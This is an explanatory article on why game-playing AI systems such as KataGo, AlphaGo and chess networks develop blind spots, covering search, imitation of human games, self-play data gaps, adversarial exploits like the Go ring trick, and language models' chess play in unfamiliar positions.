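# Training-data coverage and blind spots in game-playing AI systems

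## What do game-playing programs learn from, and what is a blind spot?

Game-playing AI systems choose moves in board games, card games or video games. The strongest ones learn from examples of play, and most of them also look ahead before they move. Go, an East Asian board game in which two players compete for territory, has been one of the main games used to test them. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In 2022, an amateur named Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, a free program that is stronger than AlphaGo. Gleave, McLean and colleagues describe his method in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023). The player draws KataGo into building a large ring of stones that is much less safe than the program estimates, and then captures the ring.

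Such rings rarely occur in human games. KataGo may have lost because its training games contained hardly any. To judge that explanation, we first need to know how these programs learn.

### The rules of Go and chess, in brief

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an intersection of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes its stones off the board.

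An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. An opponent's stone there would have no liberties, so the opponent can play there only if the move captures something. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe because the opponent would have to fill both at once. A ladder is a chase in which the defender repeatedly extends a group that is down to one liberty, gaining a second, and the attacker takes one of the two away. The stones zigzag across the board until the group is captured at the edge or reaches a friendly stone that rescues it, which can be fifteen lines from where the chase began.

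In chess, a player is in zugzwang when every legal move would worsen their position but passing, which the rules forbid, would not.

### From the board to a move

Suppose it is Black's turn. The program feeds the board into a policy network and a value network, which in most modern programs share their earlier layers and split only near the output. The policy network gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing. This probability, before any search, is called the move's prior. The value network estimates each player's chance of winning, say 55% for Black. A program could stop there and play the move with the highest prior. Gleave and colleagues compare this to intuition, and they rate KataGo without search at the level of a top European professional.

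The program looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search. The tree starts with only the current position. On each pass, the search follows a path down the tree, choosing moves by a formula that favours high priors, good results so far and few earlier visits. When it reaches a position that isn't in the tree, it adds that position and gets the value network's estimate of it. It then averages that estimate into the value of every move along the path and adds one to each move's visit count.

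Suppose Black has three candidate moves with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.0005. After 1,000 passes, the second may have received 700 visits because the positions that followed it kept scoring well, so the program plays it even though the policy network preferred the first. The third may have received no visits, in which case the program would miss it even if it were the winning move.

### Where the training positions come from

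AlphaGo first learned from human games. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), this data consisted of 160,000 expert games with 28 million positions, each paired with the move the expert chose. The policy network learned to predict that move. DeepMind then refined it through self-play, in which the program plays against itself or its earlier versions, and trained the value network on 30 million self-play positions.

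KataGo uses no human games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how it starts from random play and generates all its training data by playing against itself. On each recorded turn, the search produces a distribution of visits over moves, and the policy network learns to match it. The value network learns to predict who won. Better networks improve the search, which then produces better training targets. Because both sides improve together, the opponent is always about the right strength to learn from.

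Wu's main run lasted 19 days and produced about 241 million training samples from 4.2 million games. All the positions in a game share one result, so the value network had only 4.2 million independent results from which to learn who wins. Wu added extra targets, such as which player ends up owning each point, partly to make up for this.

People can also deliberately add positions to the training data. *Updates and a New Run*, a blog post from Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, describes self-play that explored a single Go problem instead of ordinary games. Modern programs had all failed to solve this problem. Adding such positions can cover parts of the game that neither people nor the program would otherwise reach, but only if someone thinks of them.

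### How much of the game the data covers

Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, computed the exact number of legal positions on the full board, which is about 2.08 × 10<sup>170</sup>. KataGo's public training run, to which volunteers have contributed games since November 2020, had accumulated 5,377,740,448 rows of training data from 106,306,899 games by autumn 2026. If every row held a different position, the run would have covered about one in 4 × 10<sup>160</sup> legal positions.

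That ratio overstates the problem, because most legal positions are random-looking scatters of stones that no sensible game would reach. A network can also play positions it has never seen because it generalises. After training on many ladders, it may handle a new one. Coverage is therefore more usefully defined as how often, if at all, the data contains a given *kind* of position or move. But nobody has a list of the kinds. A researcher can count rings in the data after someone has lost to one, but it is much harder to count a kind that nobody has thought of yet.

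A position can also be common in the data while most of the moves in it go unexamined. Every ordinary game of Go starts from the empty board, with 361 points to choose from, and strong players use only a handful of them. A human game record contains only the move played in each position. Self-play examines more moves, but a move with a negligible prior gets few visits or none. The next network trains on that distribution of visits, so the prior stays negligible.

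Programs try to counter this by mixing random noise into the priors at the start of each training search. In informal tests, Wu found that noise was not always enough. It could lead the search to try a good move once, but the network's first estimate of the result would be bad, so the search would not visit the move again and it would stay undiscovered.

### What counts as a blind spot

A blind spot is a class of positions where a program is reliably wrong even though its general strength suggests it should be right. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Horvitz and colleagues (2018) define blind spots more narrowly, for programs that learn from reward, as regions where an agent makes unexpected errors because its training environment differs from the real world. Applying this definition to Go would assume the cause of a program's blind spots, which researchers disagree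 about.

A blind spot is a set of similar positions that a program misplays, so an opponent who knows the pattern can recreate it. An ordinary mistake is confined to one position, and the program plays similar positions correctly.

It is hard to tell blind spots from positions that are difficult for everybody. To separate them, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from real game records and added one or two stones that changed nothing important, usually deep inside territory that one player already owned. They used a strong examiner program, running 800 passes of search, to check that the winning chances had stayed the same. Then they looked for cases where the program being tested switched from a good move to a losing one.

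In one example, KataGo, using 50 passes, correctly played a move that kills a group of white stones. When two pointless stones were added, it rescued four black stones instead and gave up far more territory. Its prior for the killing move was now so small that 50 passes were not enough to reveal the move's value. Amateur players reviewed the examples that the method found and judged the program's move obviously inferior in 90% of them.

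In the famous "brilliant move" problems in Go, the policy network may also give the best move a prior of almost zero. Lan and colleagues point out that the program's wrong answer looks reasonable to amateurs even when they know the solution. They call these problems blind spots too, but under the definition above most of them are hard problems rather than blind spots.

Lan and colleagues tested KataGo on self-play games from AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. Their attack made KataGo, using 50 passes of search, play a losing move in 58% of the games they tried. This is not a failure rate for normal play, because the attack searches through many placements of the extra stones and needs only one that works. Unlike the failures involving rings, the failures it finds may not share a theme.

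Some weaknesses also disappear when the program searches for longer. The same attack succeeded over 90% of the time against the networks without search, but it could never succeed against unlimited search, because the program would eventually examine everything. The ring trick is harder to prevent with search. Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary, a program whose only purpose is to beat one fixed opponent. It won 100% of its games against KataGo without search, 96% when KataGo simulated 4,096 moves per turn, and 72% at 10 million. More search helps, but people with ordinary hardware can't run enough of it to remove the weakness.

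### Elo, equilibrium and exploitability

How can a program be superhuman and lose like this? Part of the answer lies in what the usual measure of strength leaves out.

An Elo rating is a number computed from game results. A player who is *d* points ahead has an expected score of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ per game, so a lead of 200 points means about 0.76 and a lead of 400 means about 0.91, or odds of ten to one. Plaat estimates that search adds around 2,000 points to AlphaGo Zero's rating, which by the formula is odds of 100,000 to one against the same network playing without search. But ratings depend on which players are in the pool. KataGo's training site warns that its own ratings may be mildly inflated because its networks play only one another. A weakness that they all share and none of them exploits does not lower their ratings.

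An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each option a third of the time, and neither can do better than break even by changing strategy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that equilibria also exist for finite two-player games like chess and Go. In these games, an equilibrium amounts to perfect play, which guarantees at least the result that the starting position allows, whatever the opponent does. Nobody knows what perfect play looks like in either game.

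Exploitability measures how much more a best-responding opponent can win against a fixed strategy than against equilibrium play. For example, a player might choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per game. Against an equilibrium player, who chooses each move a third of the time, the same player breaks even on average, so the results of that match would never reveal the flaw.

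A trained program can also be much easier to beat than its results against a strong opponent suggest. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on Leduc poker, a toy version of poker. The agent seemed only moderately weak against a strategy close to equilibrium, losing 0.72 per game, but an opponent trained specifically to beat it won about 2.2 per game. By exact calculation, the agent was slightly more exploitable than a player who acts at random.

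Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly in Go, because finding a true best response requires searching the whole game tree, but training an adversary gives a lower bound. Exploitability also distinguishes poorly between programs in such games. As Timbers and colleagues observe, a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest asking how much training it takes to learn the exploit, which seems the better question. The exploiter need not play well, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) stresses that its adversaries do not win by playing strong Go.

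### Missing data, or a failure to learn

Blind spots have two competing explanations. Either the training data lacked the case, or the network could not learn it from the data it had. If the data was the problem, adding positions of the missing kind should fix the play, including in variants that nobody added. If the network was the problem, it may play the added positions correctly but fail on other variants.

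A network's design could plausibly cause a blind spot. KataGo's 2019 network was convolutional. Each layer combined information from neighbouring points, so information about one corner reached another only after many layers. Wu added components that summarise the whole board, and they greatly improved the later stages of training. In August 2026 the KataGo project began moving its self-play to transformers, which can relate distant points directly. If a blind spot persisted after this change, convolution would be a less likely cause.

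Blind spots can also come from the training signal. When a program loses because it misjudged one region, the result alone does not identify that region. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) studied programs in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play system for Go, chess and shogi. It used two small games in which exact solvers can grade every move: Connect Four and Chomp, in which players bite pieces off a chocolate bar. The programs played very well but repeatedly deviated from perfect play, and training on stronger targets from the solvers substantially reduced the gap. This suggests that missing positions are not the only cause of blind spots, at least in games of that size.

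The two explanations are hard to distinguish in self-play because the program generates its own data. If the value network wrongly rates a kind of position as lost, the program avoids such positions and never plays the games that could have corrected the estimate.

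## What does a program trained on human games fail to learn?

People choose the positions in human game records, so the program's own misjudgements don't affect which positions it learns from. AlphaGo and leading programs for StarCraft II and Diplomacy started from such records. But people also avoid large parts of a game, and a program that learns to predict their moves gets little practice there. It also learns how often people play a move, which is different from how good the move is.

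### Predicting the next move

Each training sample is a position and the move a player made there. To train the policy network, programmers minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for one sample is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the player's move. The loss is 0.69 if the network gave that move a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. Each training step changes the network slightly to lower the average loss over a batch of samples.

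Suppose that one position occurs many times in the data, and that people play move A in 70% of cases, B in 25% and C in 5%. The average loss on this position is

$$-(0.7\ln p_A + 0.25\ln p_B + 0.05\ln p_C)$$

and it reaches its minimum, about 0.75, when the network's probabilities are exactly 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. Now suppose that C wins and the other two moves lose. A network that gave C a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each would play this position far better, but its loss would be about 2.85. Further training would push it back towards the human frequencies, because nothing in the loss depends on who won.

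The training loss is an average over all the data, so rare positions hardly affect it. If one type of position makes up 1 in 100,000 samples, reducing the network's loss on that type by 1 reduces the average by only 0.00001. That is a large improvement on those positions, enough to raise the probability of the right move from 0.1 to 0.27. Reducing the loss by just 0.001 on a type that makes up 1 in 50 samples would reduce the average by twice as much.

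Rarity matters most when a network can't fit all its training data. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained forerunners of AlphaGo's policy network on 27.4 million positions. One of them predicted 55% of the moves in its training data and 54.5% in games it had never seen. Because the difference was so small, they concluded that the network was underfitting and still had more to learn from the same data. The main part of their training used batches of 128 positions, so a type of position that made up 1 in 100,000 of the data would appear about once in 780 steps, and the other steps would adjust the same network for other positions.

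The problem is also hard to detect from prediction accuracy, which would fall by only a thousandth of a percentage point if a network got every position of that type wrong.

### What the records leave out

Some moves are rare in human records because the players are good. Strong players avoid lines with known refutations, so the records seldom show the refutations. Because players also resign when they are clearly losing, the records of those games show how the winner got ahead but not how to finish the game. Openings follow fashion, so a few have thousands of examples each while other playable openings have almost none.

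In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) measured how quickly chess games reach positions missing from the records. They simulated 50 games, choosing each move from the three that the chess engine Stockfish rated highest, and looked up every position in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players. Coverage was high at first, dropped rapidly, and was lowest around move thirty, when about twenty pieces were left. The moves were sensible by the engine's standards, so a game does not have to be strange to reach positions missing from the database.

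Refutations missing from the training data can cause crude errors. In *SL vs RL*, a 2019 discussion among chess programmers, Whittington described a program whose network had been trained on sensible games. In some positions, Black's queen gave check on a square where White could capture it and win. The network gave the king's escape moves normal probabilities, such as 0.25 and 0.12, but gave the capture about 0.005. Whittington attributed this to the training games, which had almost no examples of the capture because sensible players almost never leave a queen there.

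The same error then affected the program's own play. When it considered giving a check like this, its search ranked the queen's capture so low among the opponent's replies that it never examined that move. The program therefore rated the check as excellent and gave away its queen.

Half-finished exchanges caused a similar problem for the value network. If White captures a knight and Black is about to take one back, Black is a knight behind for one turn. Because strong players usually start such exchanges only when the other side can take back, most positions in the data where the player to move is a piece down are about equal. Whittington's network learned to rate such positions as equal in general, even when the player had nothing to take back.

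Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, replied that a network inside a search tree often has to refute bad moves that strong players would never make. He added that self-play has the same problem. Another programmer, H. G. Muller, suggested training on games where a strong player easily beats a weak one, or inserting a random move into a good game. Whittington wondered what result to record for the altered games, and whether one random move in eighty would be enough. His quick fix was to add 0.005 to every prior so that the search would not completely overlook any move.

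These are one programmer's observations of a small program, and the thread contains no controlled comparison. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) compared networks of the same design trained on different chess positions. One learned from 13.3 million puzzle positions, which typically come just after a player's mistake. Another learned from games that Stockfish played against weakened versions of itself. On checkmate puzzles, the first found the best move in 81.7% of positions and the second in 2.2%.

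This is weaker support for Whittington than it seems, because the second network had only 54,681 positions to learn from, less than half a percent of what the first had. It produced a legal move in 28% of the puzzle positions, so it had barely learned the rules. The weakened opponents presumably made plenty of blunders too. A fair test would need equal amounts of data, with and without the blunders.

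### How one unusual move leads to another

The errors described so far concern single positions, but they can compound over a whole game because each move determines which positions come next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell analysed this problem in 2011 for programs that imitate an expert.

A program that errs in 1% of the positions from the expert's own games would make one error on average over 100 moves if it always stayed in such positions. But its first error may lead to a position that the expert would never have reached, where the 1% figure no longer applies. In the worst case, every move after the first error is also wrong, and the expected number of wrong moves in 100 rises to about 37.

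If the error rate is $\varepsilon$ and the game lasts $T$ moves, the total error added by imitation can grow as fast as $\varepsilon T^2$, so doubling the game's length can quadruple it. This is an upper limit, and a network that has learned to recover from mistakes will do much better. A chess program that makes a slightly unusual move often ends up in an ordinary position.

In a game, the opponent can make an unusual move on purpose, and the program's error rate in ordinary games is then a poor predictor of what will happen next.

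Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy was to let the program play, collect the positions it reached, and ask the expert what to do in each. A strong engine can supply these answers where a fixed archive of human games can't, but they are only useful in positions the engine evaluates accurately.

### AlphaGo's human-trained network

Networks trained to predict human moves, as in AlphaGo's first stage, could beat a weaker Go program but usually lost to a stronger one that simulated games before each move. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) reported prediction accuracies of 41.1% and 44.4% on two collections of games. Its networks consistently beat GNU Go, an older program, without looking ahead. Maddison and colleagues reached 55% shortly afterwards. Their best network won 97% of its games against GNU Go, but only 11% against Pachi, a stronger program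 that ran 100,000 simulated games before each move.

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), Silver, Huang and colleagues trained AlphaGo's 13-layer policy network on games from KGS, an online Go server. The network predicted 57.0% of the moves in games held back from training. That is better than it sounds, because several moves are often reasonable. One of Maddison's co-authors, a strong amateur ranked 6 dan, correctly predicted about 52% of moves from the same server.

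The mix of players also affected what the network learned. KGS had more games by lower-ranked players than by higher-ranked ones, so Maddison and colleagues warned that a network trained simply on all the games would mostly imitate the weaker players. Training only on the best players' games would have discarded most of the data. The researchers instead gave the network the player's rank as an extra input and set it to the highest rank during play. Against a fixed opponent, the same network won 49% of games when imitating a 1-dan player and 68% when imitating a 9-dan player. It had learned some stronger play that it would not have shown when imitating an average player.

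The network was worse at predicting rare moves. The expert's move was among its ten most likely moves in 94% of positions. In the other 6%, the expert's move ranked below ten alternatives, so any search guided by the network would start with a low prior for it. Some of those moves were surely mistakes or matters of taste, but accuracy alone can't distinguish them from the brilliant exceptions.

AlphaGo's second training stage improved the policy network through self-play. The new version beat the human-trained one in more than 80% of games when neither used search. But the full AlphaGo program, which did use search, played better when the weaker, human-trained network supplied the move probabilities. Silver and colleagues suggested that people choose a varied set of promising moves, while self-play had concentrated on the single best one. If so, training on human games led the search to consider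 a wider range of moves in each position.

Human game records were worse than self-play games for training a network to judge who was winning. A value network trained on the KGS games could memorise the results, because all the positions in a game share one result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Training on self-play positions, each from a different game, gave errors of 0.226 and 0.234.

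### Can imitation beat the players it copies?

Some programs are meant to reproduce human errors. McIlroy-Young and colleagues released Maia in 2020, a set of chess networks that each imitate online players of a particular strength. Maia is correct when it predicts a blunder that most players at that level would make. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a Go network from 2024 that predicts human moves across ranks and historical periods. One suggested use is to estimate whether a player of a given rank would miss a good move. A low probability from such a network means that people rarely play the move, but the move may still be good.

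A program trained to imitate human players can still play better than they do. Suppose many players each find the best move 40% of the time, and choose any other given move at most 10% of the time. A network trained on their games will give the best move a probability of 0.4, so a program that always plays the most likely move will play the best one every time.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this effect in chess in 2024. Their network learned only to predict moves in recorded games, but could play better than any individual player in the data when it strongly favoured the moves it predicted as most likely. A network may also combine one player's skill in openings with another's in endgames. These results are evidence that a program trained on human games can become better than the humans who played them.

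Averaging over many players' moves cancels out their errors only if the players make different ones. If 60% of players fall into the same trap, a program that picks the most likely move will fall into it every time, which is worse than the average player. Averaging also needs examples of several players facing the same kind of position. It can therefore make a program much stronger in general while leaving its play in the rarest positions as weak as before, and this wider gap makes the weakness look like a blind spot.

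### Chess networks in unfamiliar positions

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Karvonen trained small language models, which predict the next piece of text, on the written moves of 16 million online chess games. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. By the tenth turn, every game in a sample of 100 matched no game in the training data, so the model wasn't simply repeating old games.

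From the normal starting position, this model won 69.6% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish. When the games began with 20 random moves, it won 16.7%. Random openings can give either side an advantage, but that alone should pull the results towards an even score, not make the model lose most of its games.

The model was able to play these positions better than it had. Karvonen had found that it estimates how strong the players are, which helps it predict their moves. He extracted the difference between its internal activity in games by strong and weak players, and added that difference while the model played. Its win rate after random openings rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. A likely explanation is that 20 random moves look like weak play, so the model had been predicting more weak moves. If so, part of the drop in win rate came from accurate imitation, and more training on the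 same objective might not remove it. The rest may come from unfamiliarity with such positions.

Training on games labelled by an engine avoids the weak play that comes from copying human moves. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues trained chess networks on positions from 10 million online games, using Stockfish's judgements of the legal moves as labels where earlier work had used the human moves. The positions in the training data still depend on what people usually play, even though the labels no longer do.

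Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, used the same data to test the effect of leaving out a known kind of position. They removed positions where a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions arise only after a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. The removed positions made up only about 2.5 million of some 528 million.

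The network still made legal moves in about 97% of positions of the kinds removed from its training data. It agreed with Stockfish's first choice in only 30% of them, compared with 56% of ordinary test positions. But a player with three queens often has many winning moves, so choosing a different one isn't necessarily a mistake. Puzzles are a better test because they normally have only one good move. The network agreed with Stockfish on 67.7% of puzzles of the removed kinds and 70.5% of ordinary ones. The missing data did little harm in this case, probably because the pieces and tactics were familiar even though the combination was new.

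On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% of the network's moves were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice.

Mészáros and colleagues also tested the network on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces on the back row. In a tournament with five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network finished third in normal chess and fifth in Chess960. Against people and programs on the website Lichess, its ratings in the two games were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. They suspect that human opponents also rely on memorised openings and so play worse in Chess960 too, while Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position. If so, the network was weaker at Chess960, but ordinary opponents couldn't take advantage of it.

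### General language models at the chessboard

General-purpose language models are trained on text that includes chess, but nobody outside the companies that build them knows which games were in the data. Pleiss and colleagues therefore used how often a position occurs in strong players' games as a proxy for how well the training data covered it. They asked the models for one move in each of 1,500 positions: 500 opening positions found in at least 1,000 database games, 500 positions reached after ten random moves by each side, and 500 boards with randomly placed pieces.

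They scored each move by how much worse it made the position according to Stockfish, measured in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000, which was also the maximum. The table shows average losses, with the share of illegal moves in brackets. The GPT-5 rows come from a second scoring that used a different move notation and a shallower Stockfish search, so small differences between models mean little.

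| Model | Common openings | After random moves | Randomly placed pieces |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8.2%) | 729 (51.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 (2.2%) | 434 (17.0%) | 830 (72.0%) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 (3.0%) | 441 (21.0%) | 838 (65.0%) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 (0%) | 70 (0%) | 287 (12.4%) |

Every model got much worse as the positions became less familiar. The first three, which could reason little or not at all before answering, lost the equivalent of two to four pawns per move after a random opening. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made no illegal moves in those positions and avoided most of its other losses. It evidently knew the rules well enough to apply them there when it had time to reason.

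Pleiss and colleagues see the results as evidence that the models depend heavily on familiar patterns. The random boards are a poor measure of that dependence, because they differ from the common openings in more than familiarity. The player to move was in check in 54% of the random boards, compared with 0.4% of the common openings, and these checks accounted for most of the illegal moves. Claude also hit the limit on answer length on 40% of the random boards. Excluding those answers lowers its illegal-move rate there from 72% to 54%.

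Leela Chess Zero, the chess engine used for comparison, also did worse on random boards. Its average loss rose from about 4 to 54 centipawns, a factor of nearly 14. GPT-5's rose by a factor of about 16 with minimal reasoning and 25 with moderate reasoning. A large relative increase therefore also occurs outside language models, although Leela's moves remained far better. The positions after random opening moves are the more useful comparison because they keep nearly all the pieces and rarely involve a check. Performance still drops substantially in those positions.

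Tests that use whole games usually start from familiar positions. *LLM CHESS* (2025) evaluated more than 50 models in full games and rated OpenAI's o3, on a low reasoning setting, at only 758 against engines. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models play one another from the normal start and from 20 popular two-move openings. These openings are also familiar, so neither kind of game shows how the models would play from a random start.

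The comparison with Mészáros's network suggests that illegal moves, at least, are not inevitable when a program learns by prediction. Her network did not search ahead or choose from a list of legal moves, but it was trained on over half a billion chess positions. At least 96% of its moves were legal when the starting rows were shuffled into arrangements that never appeared in its training data.

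## Does self-play remove the gaps?

Self-play frees a program from the habits of human players. It can produce millions of games, some with openings that no person has tried. But the same program plays both sides, so the data leaves out whatever that program avoids.

### Which positions enter the data

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero. The network began with random weights. Every game started from the empty board, and one network chose the moves for both sides, using 1,600 passes of search per move. The training process drew batches of 2,048 positions at random from the most recent 500,000 games. After every 1,000 batches, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it replaced that network in generating the self-play games.

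Self-play data includes a position only if the program would choose every move that leads to it, for both Black and White. If the program wrongly rejects an attack when playing Black, it also gets no practice defending against that attack as White.

Old games also drop out of the training data. The first training run produced 4.9 million games in three days, so by the end the 500,000 most recent games were only about the last tenth. The games from the first hours, with their blunders and the moves that exploited them, had dropped out long before.

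AlphaGo Zero's requirement that a new network win more than 55% of its games against the current best network does not protect rare skills either. A network that has become worse at some unusual tactic can still pass if it plays ordinary positions slightly better. AlphaZero had no such test. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes updating a single network continually and always using the latest version to generate games.

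Wu reports that KataGo searches thoroughly on only a quarter of the turns in its self-play games and records only those turns for training. On the other turns it searches quickly, without the random noise that encourages unusual moves. This produces more finished games for the same computing power.

There is some evidence that self-play moved AlphaGo Zero away from human positions. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human games. AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training, but the human-trained network remained better at predicting professionals' moves and the winners of their games. The result for winners is harder to interpret, because the winner of a human game depends partly on later human mistakes, which a network trained on human games can learn to expect.

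Programs trained by self-play still learn some of what people know. AlphaZero discovered each of the twelve most popular human chess openings by itself and played them often during training. It convincingly beat Stockfish in matches that started from each of them. In Go, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences but later replaced some of them with new variations. Once a program stops playing a sequence, the recent games it trains on soon contain few examples of it.

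### What keeps the games varied

Without some randomness, a fixed network would play nearly the same game every time. AlphaGo Zero therefore chose each of the first 30 moves with a probability proportional to the number of visits the move received in the search. It would play a move with 16 of the 1,600 visits 1% of the time, and would never play a move with no visits. After move 30, for most of the game, it always played the most visited move.

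AlphaGo Zero added noise to the priors, but the noise is independent on each turn, and many tactics need several unusual moves in a row. If a tactic needs five moves and the program would play each one 1% of the time, self-play will complete it about once in ten billion opportunities. AlphaGo Zero's longer run produced 29 million games in 40 days.

Resignation saves time but removes the ends of games from the training data. AlphaGo Zero played 10% of its games to the end without resigning, and used them to set a threshold at which fewer than 5% of resignations would have given up a winnable game. This check can only detect wins that the program can play. If a position looks hopeless but has a way to win that the program never considers, the program will lose anyway, and resigning there will count as correct.

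Resigning too early can also distort the data. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes Facebook's open reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go. Early in training, the network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned prematurely and the stored games became less varied. The team corrected this by sampling equal numbers of games won by Black and by White for training.

Some self-play programs vary the starting conditions. KataGo trains on several board sizes and rule sets. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) began about half of the games with zero to eight random legal moves and most of the others from positions saved during earlier self-play. Random moves can reach openings that neither side would have chosen, but both sides then go back to playing the moves they prefer.

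### Ladders

The ladder is the best-known tactic that self-play programs in Go have struggled with. If a ladder works for White, every stone Black adds during the chase makes the loss bigger, so a competent Black player plays elsewhere. If it doesn't work, White does not start the chase, because a failed ladder leaves White's own stones badly exposed. Good players know how a ladder would end, so their games contain its first moves at most.

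Early in self-play, both sides are weak enough to play into long chases by mistake, but they stop doing so as they improve. In the discussion that Whittington started, Rémi Coulom wrote that programs rapidly forget the weak moves of early self-play, and that AlphaZero's method has "a very severe problem with ladders". If the current games contain no long chases, training on them can damage what the network has learned about ladders.

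A Go program still has to determine whether a ladder works before it cuts off a stone. Either the value network predicts the result correctly from the first position, or the search follows the chase to the end, which can take 30 moves or more. If the search sends 90% of its passes down the right path at every step, at most about 4% of them, or 68 out of 1,600, get 30 moves deep. If it sends 70%, the expected number out of 1,600 is 0.04, so the search would almost never reach the end of the ladder.

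Developers reported that self-play Go systems had trouble with ladders. Beginners learn ladders in their first lessons, but Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training. ELF OpenGo trained on about 20 million self-play games and, according to Tian and colleagues, never fully mastered them. Facebook AI (2019) noted that human players commonly look 30 or more moves ahead in ladders.

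These reports don't show that forgetting was the cause. If a program learned ladders from its early games and then forgot them, it should have played them better early on than later, but AlphaGo Zero played them better later. Tian and colleagues describe ladders as one of several kinds of move that the network learns slowly because they require a lot of lookahead. Tracing a diagonal path across the board may be difficult for a network however many examples it gets. Both causes may contribute, since a shortage of examples most affects tactics that take many examples to learn. Adding played-out ladders to the training games, and changing nothing else, would help separate the two causes.

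KataGo uses ordinary code to read ladders and mark the stones that they would capture, and its network receives these marks along with the board. This helps with ladders but not with tactics that the programmers did not think to mark.

ELF OpenGo beat professionals despite its weakness with ladders. An early version won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players, using about 80,000 passes of search per move. In some games, its estimated chance of winning suddenly fell. Tian and colleagues see these drops as signs of weaknesses, including ladders, but the professionals could not keep their advantage. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still gives ELF OpenGo's trouble with ladders as an example of the flaws in this kind of training, though it cites the 2019 results rather than a new test.

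### A chess program that could not finish won games

Ladders disappear from the data because good players avoid them. Very one-sided positions can disappear because players resign or because programmers leave them out. Whittington noticed that the network in Leela Chess Zero could play very badly when one side was far ahead, and guessed that its training had not included such games.

Braun describes a more serious case in an AlphaZero-style chess program that he trained on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The endings of very long games are noisy, and he did not want them to dominate the training data, so an early design left them out of the main training set. It also searched less deeply there, because a thorough search seemed wasted on positions the network would not train on. At the worst point, the design excluded about one move in seven.

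The program often reached a winning position but failed to win before the game hit the maximum length, because it had little training on endings and its search was too shallow to make up for that.

The unfinished games then damaged the rest of the training. A game that reaches the length limit has no winner for the value network to learn from, so the program used its own estimate from the last search. That estimate came from a shallow search in the kind of position that the network had hardly trained on, yet it became the target for every recorded position in the game, including the opening. Training on these targets made the network worse at judging and playing positions, so it left even more games unfinished, which produced more unreliable targets.

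During the worst period, 27–32% of games reached the length limit unfinished. These games supplied the targets for 36–38% of new training positions, a larger share because they were the longest games. Waiting for the bad data to drop out of storage did not reliably fix the problem, because the network trained on it was already generating the replacement games.

After Braun put fully searched endings back into the training data and ran a full search where a game was cut off, the program could finish won games again. But he had also changed the resignation settings, the length limit and the reward for winning quickly around the same time, so it's unclear how much the missing endings alone had mattered.

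He tested the replacement targets separately. In 2,282 positions, he let the game continue past the cutoff to learn the real result. With an early network, a search at the cutoff predicted that result with a mean squared error of 0.444, compared with 0.491 for a simple piece count. With a later network, the errors were 0.193 and 0.388. Better targets might therefore have helped even if the endings had stayed out of the data, much as they helped the Connect Four programs that learned from exact solvers.

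### Beating yourself is not the same as improving

Self-play can also lose skills by cycling through strategies. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program plays rock 80% of the time and the other two options 10% each. A new version that trains against it learns to favour paper. If it plays paper 80% of the time and the other two 10% each, it wins 66% of rounds and draws 17%, for a score of 0.745 if a draw counts as half a win. The next version favours scissors and beats the paper player by the same margin. The one after that favours rock, as the original did.

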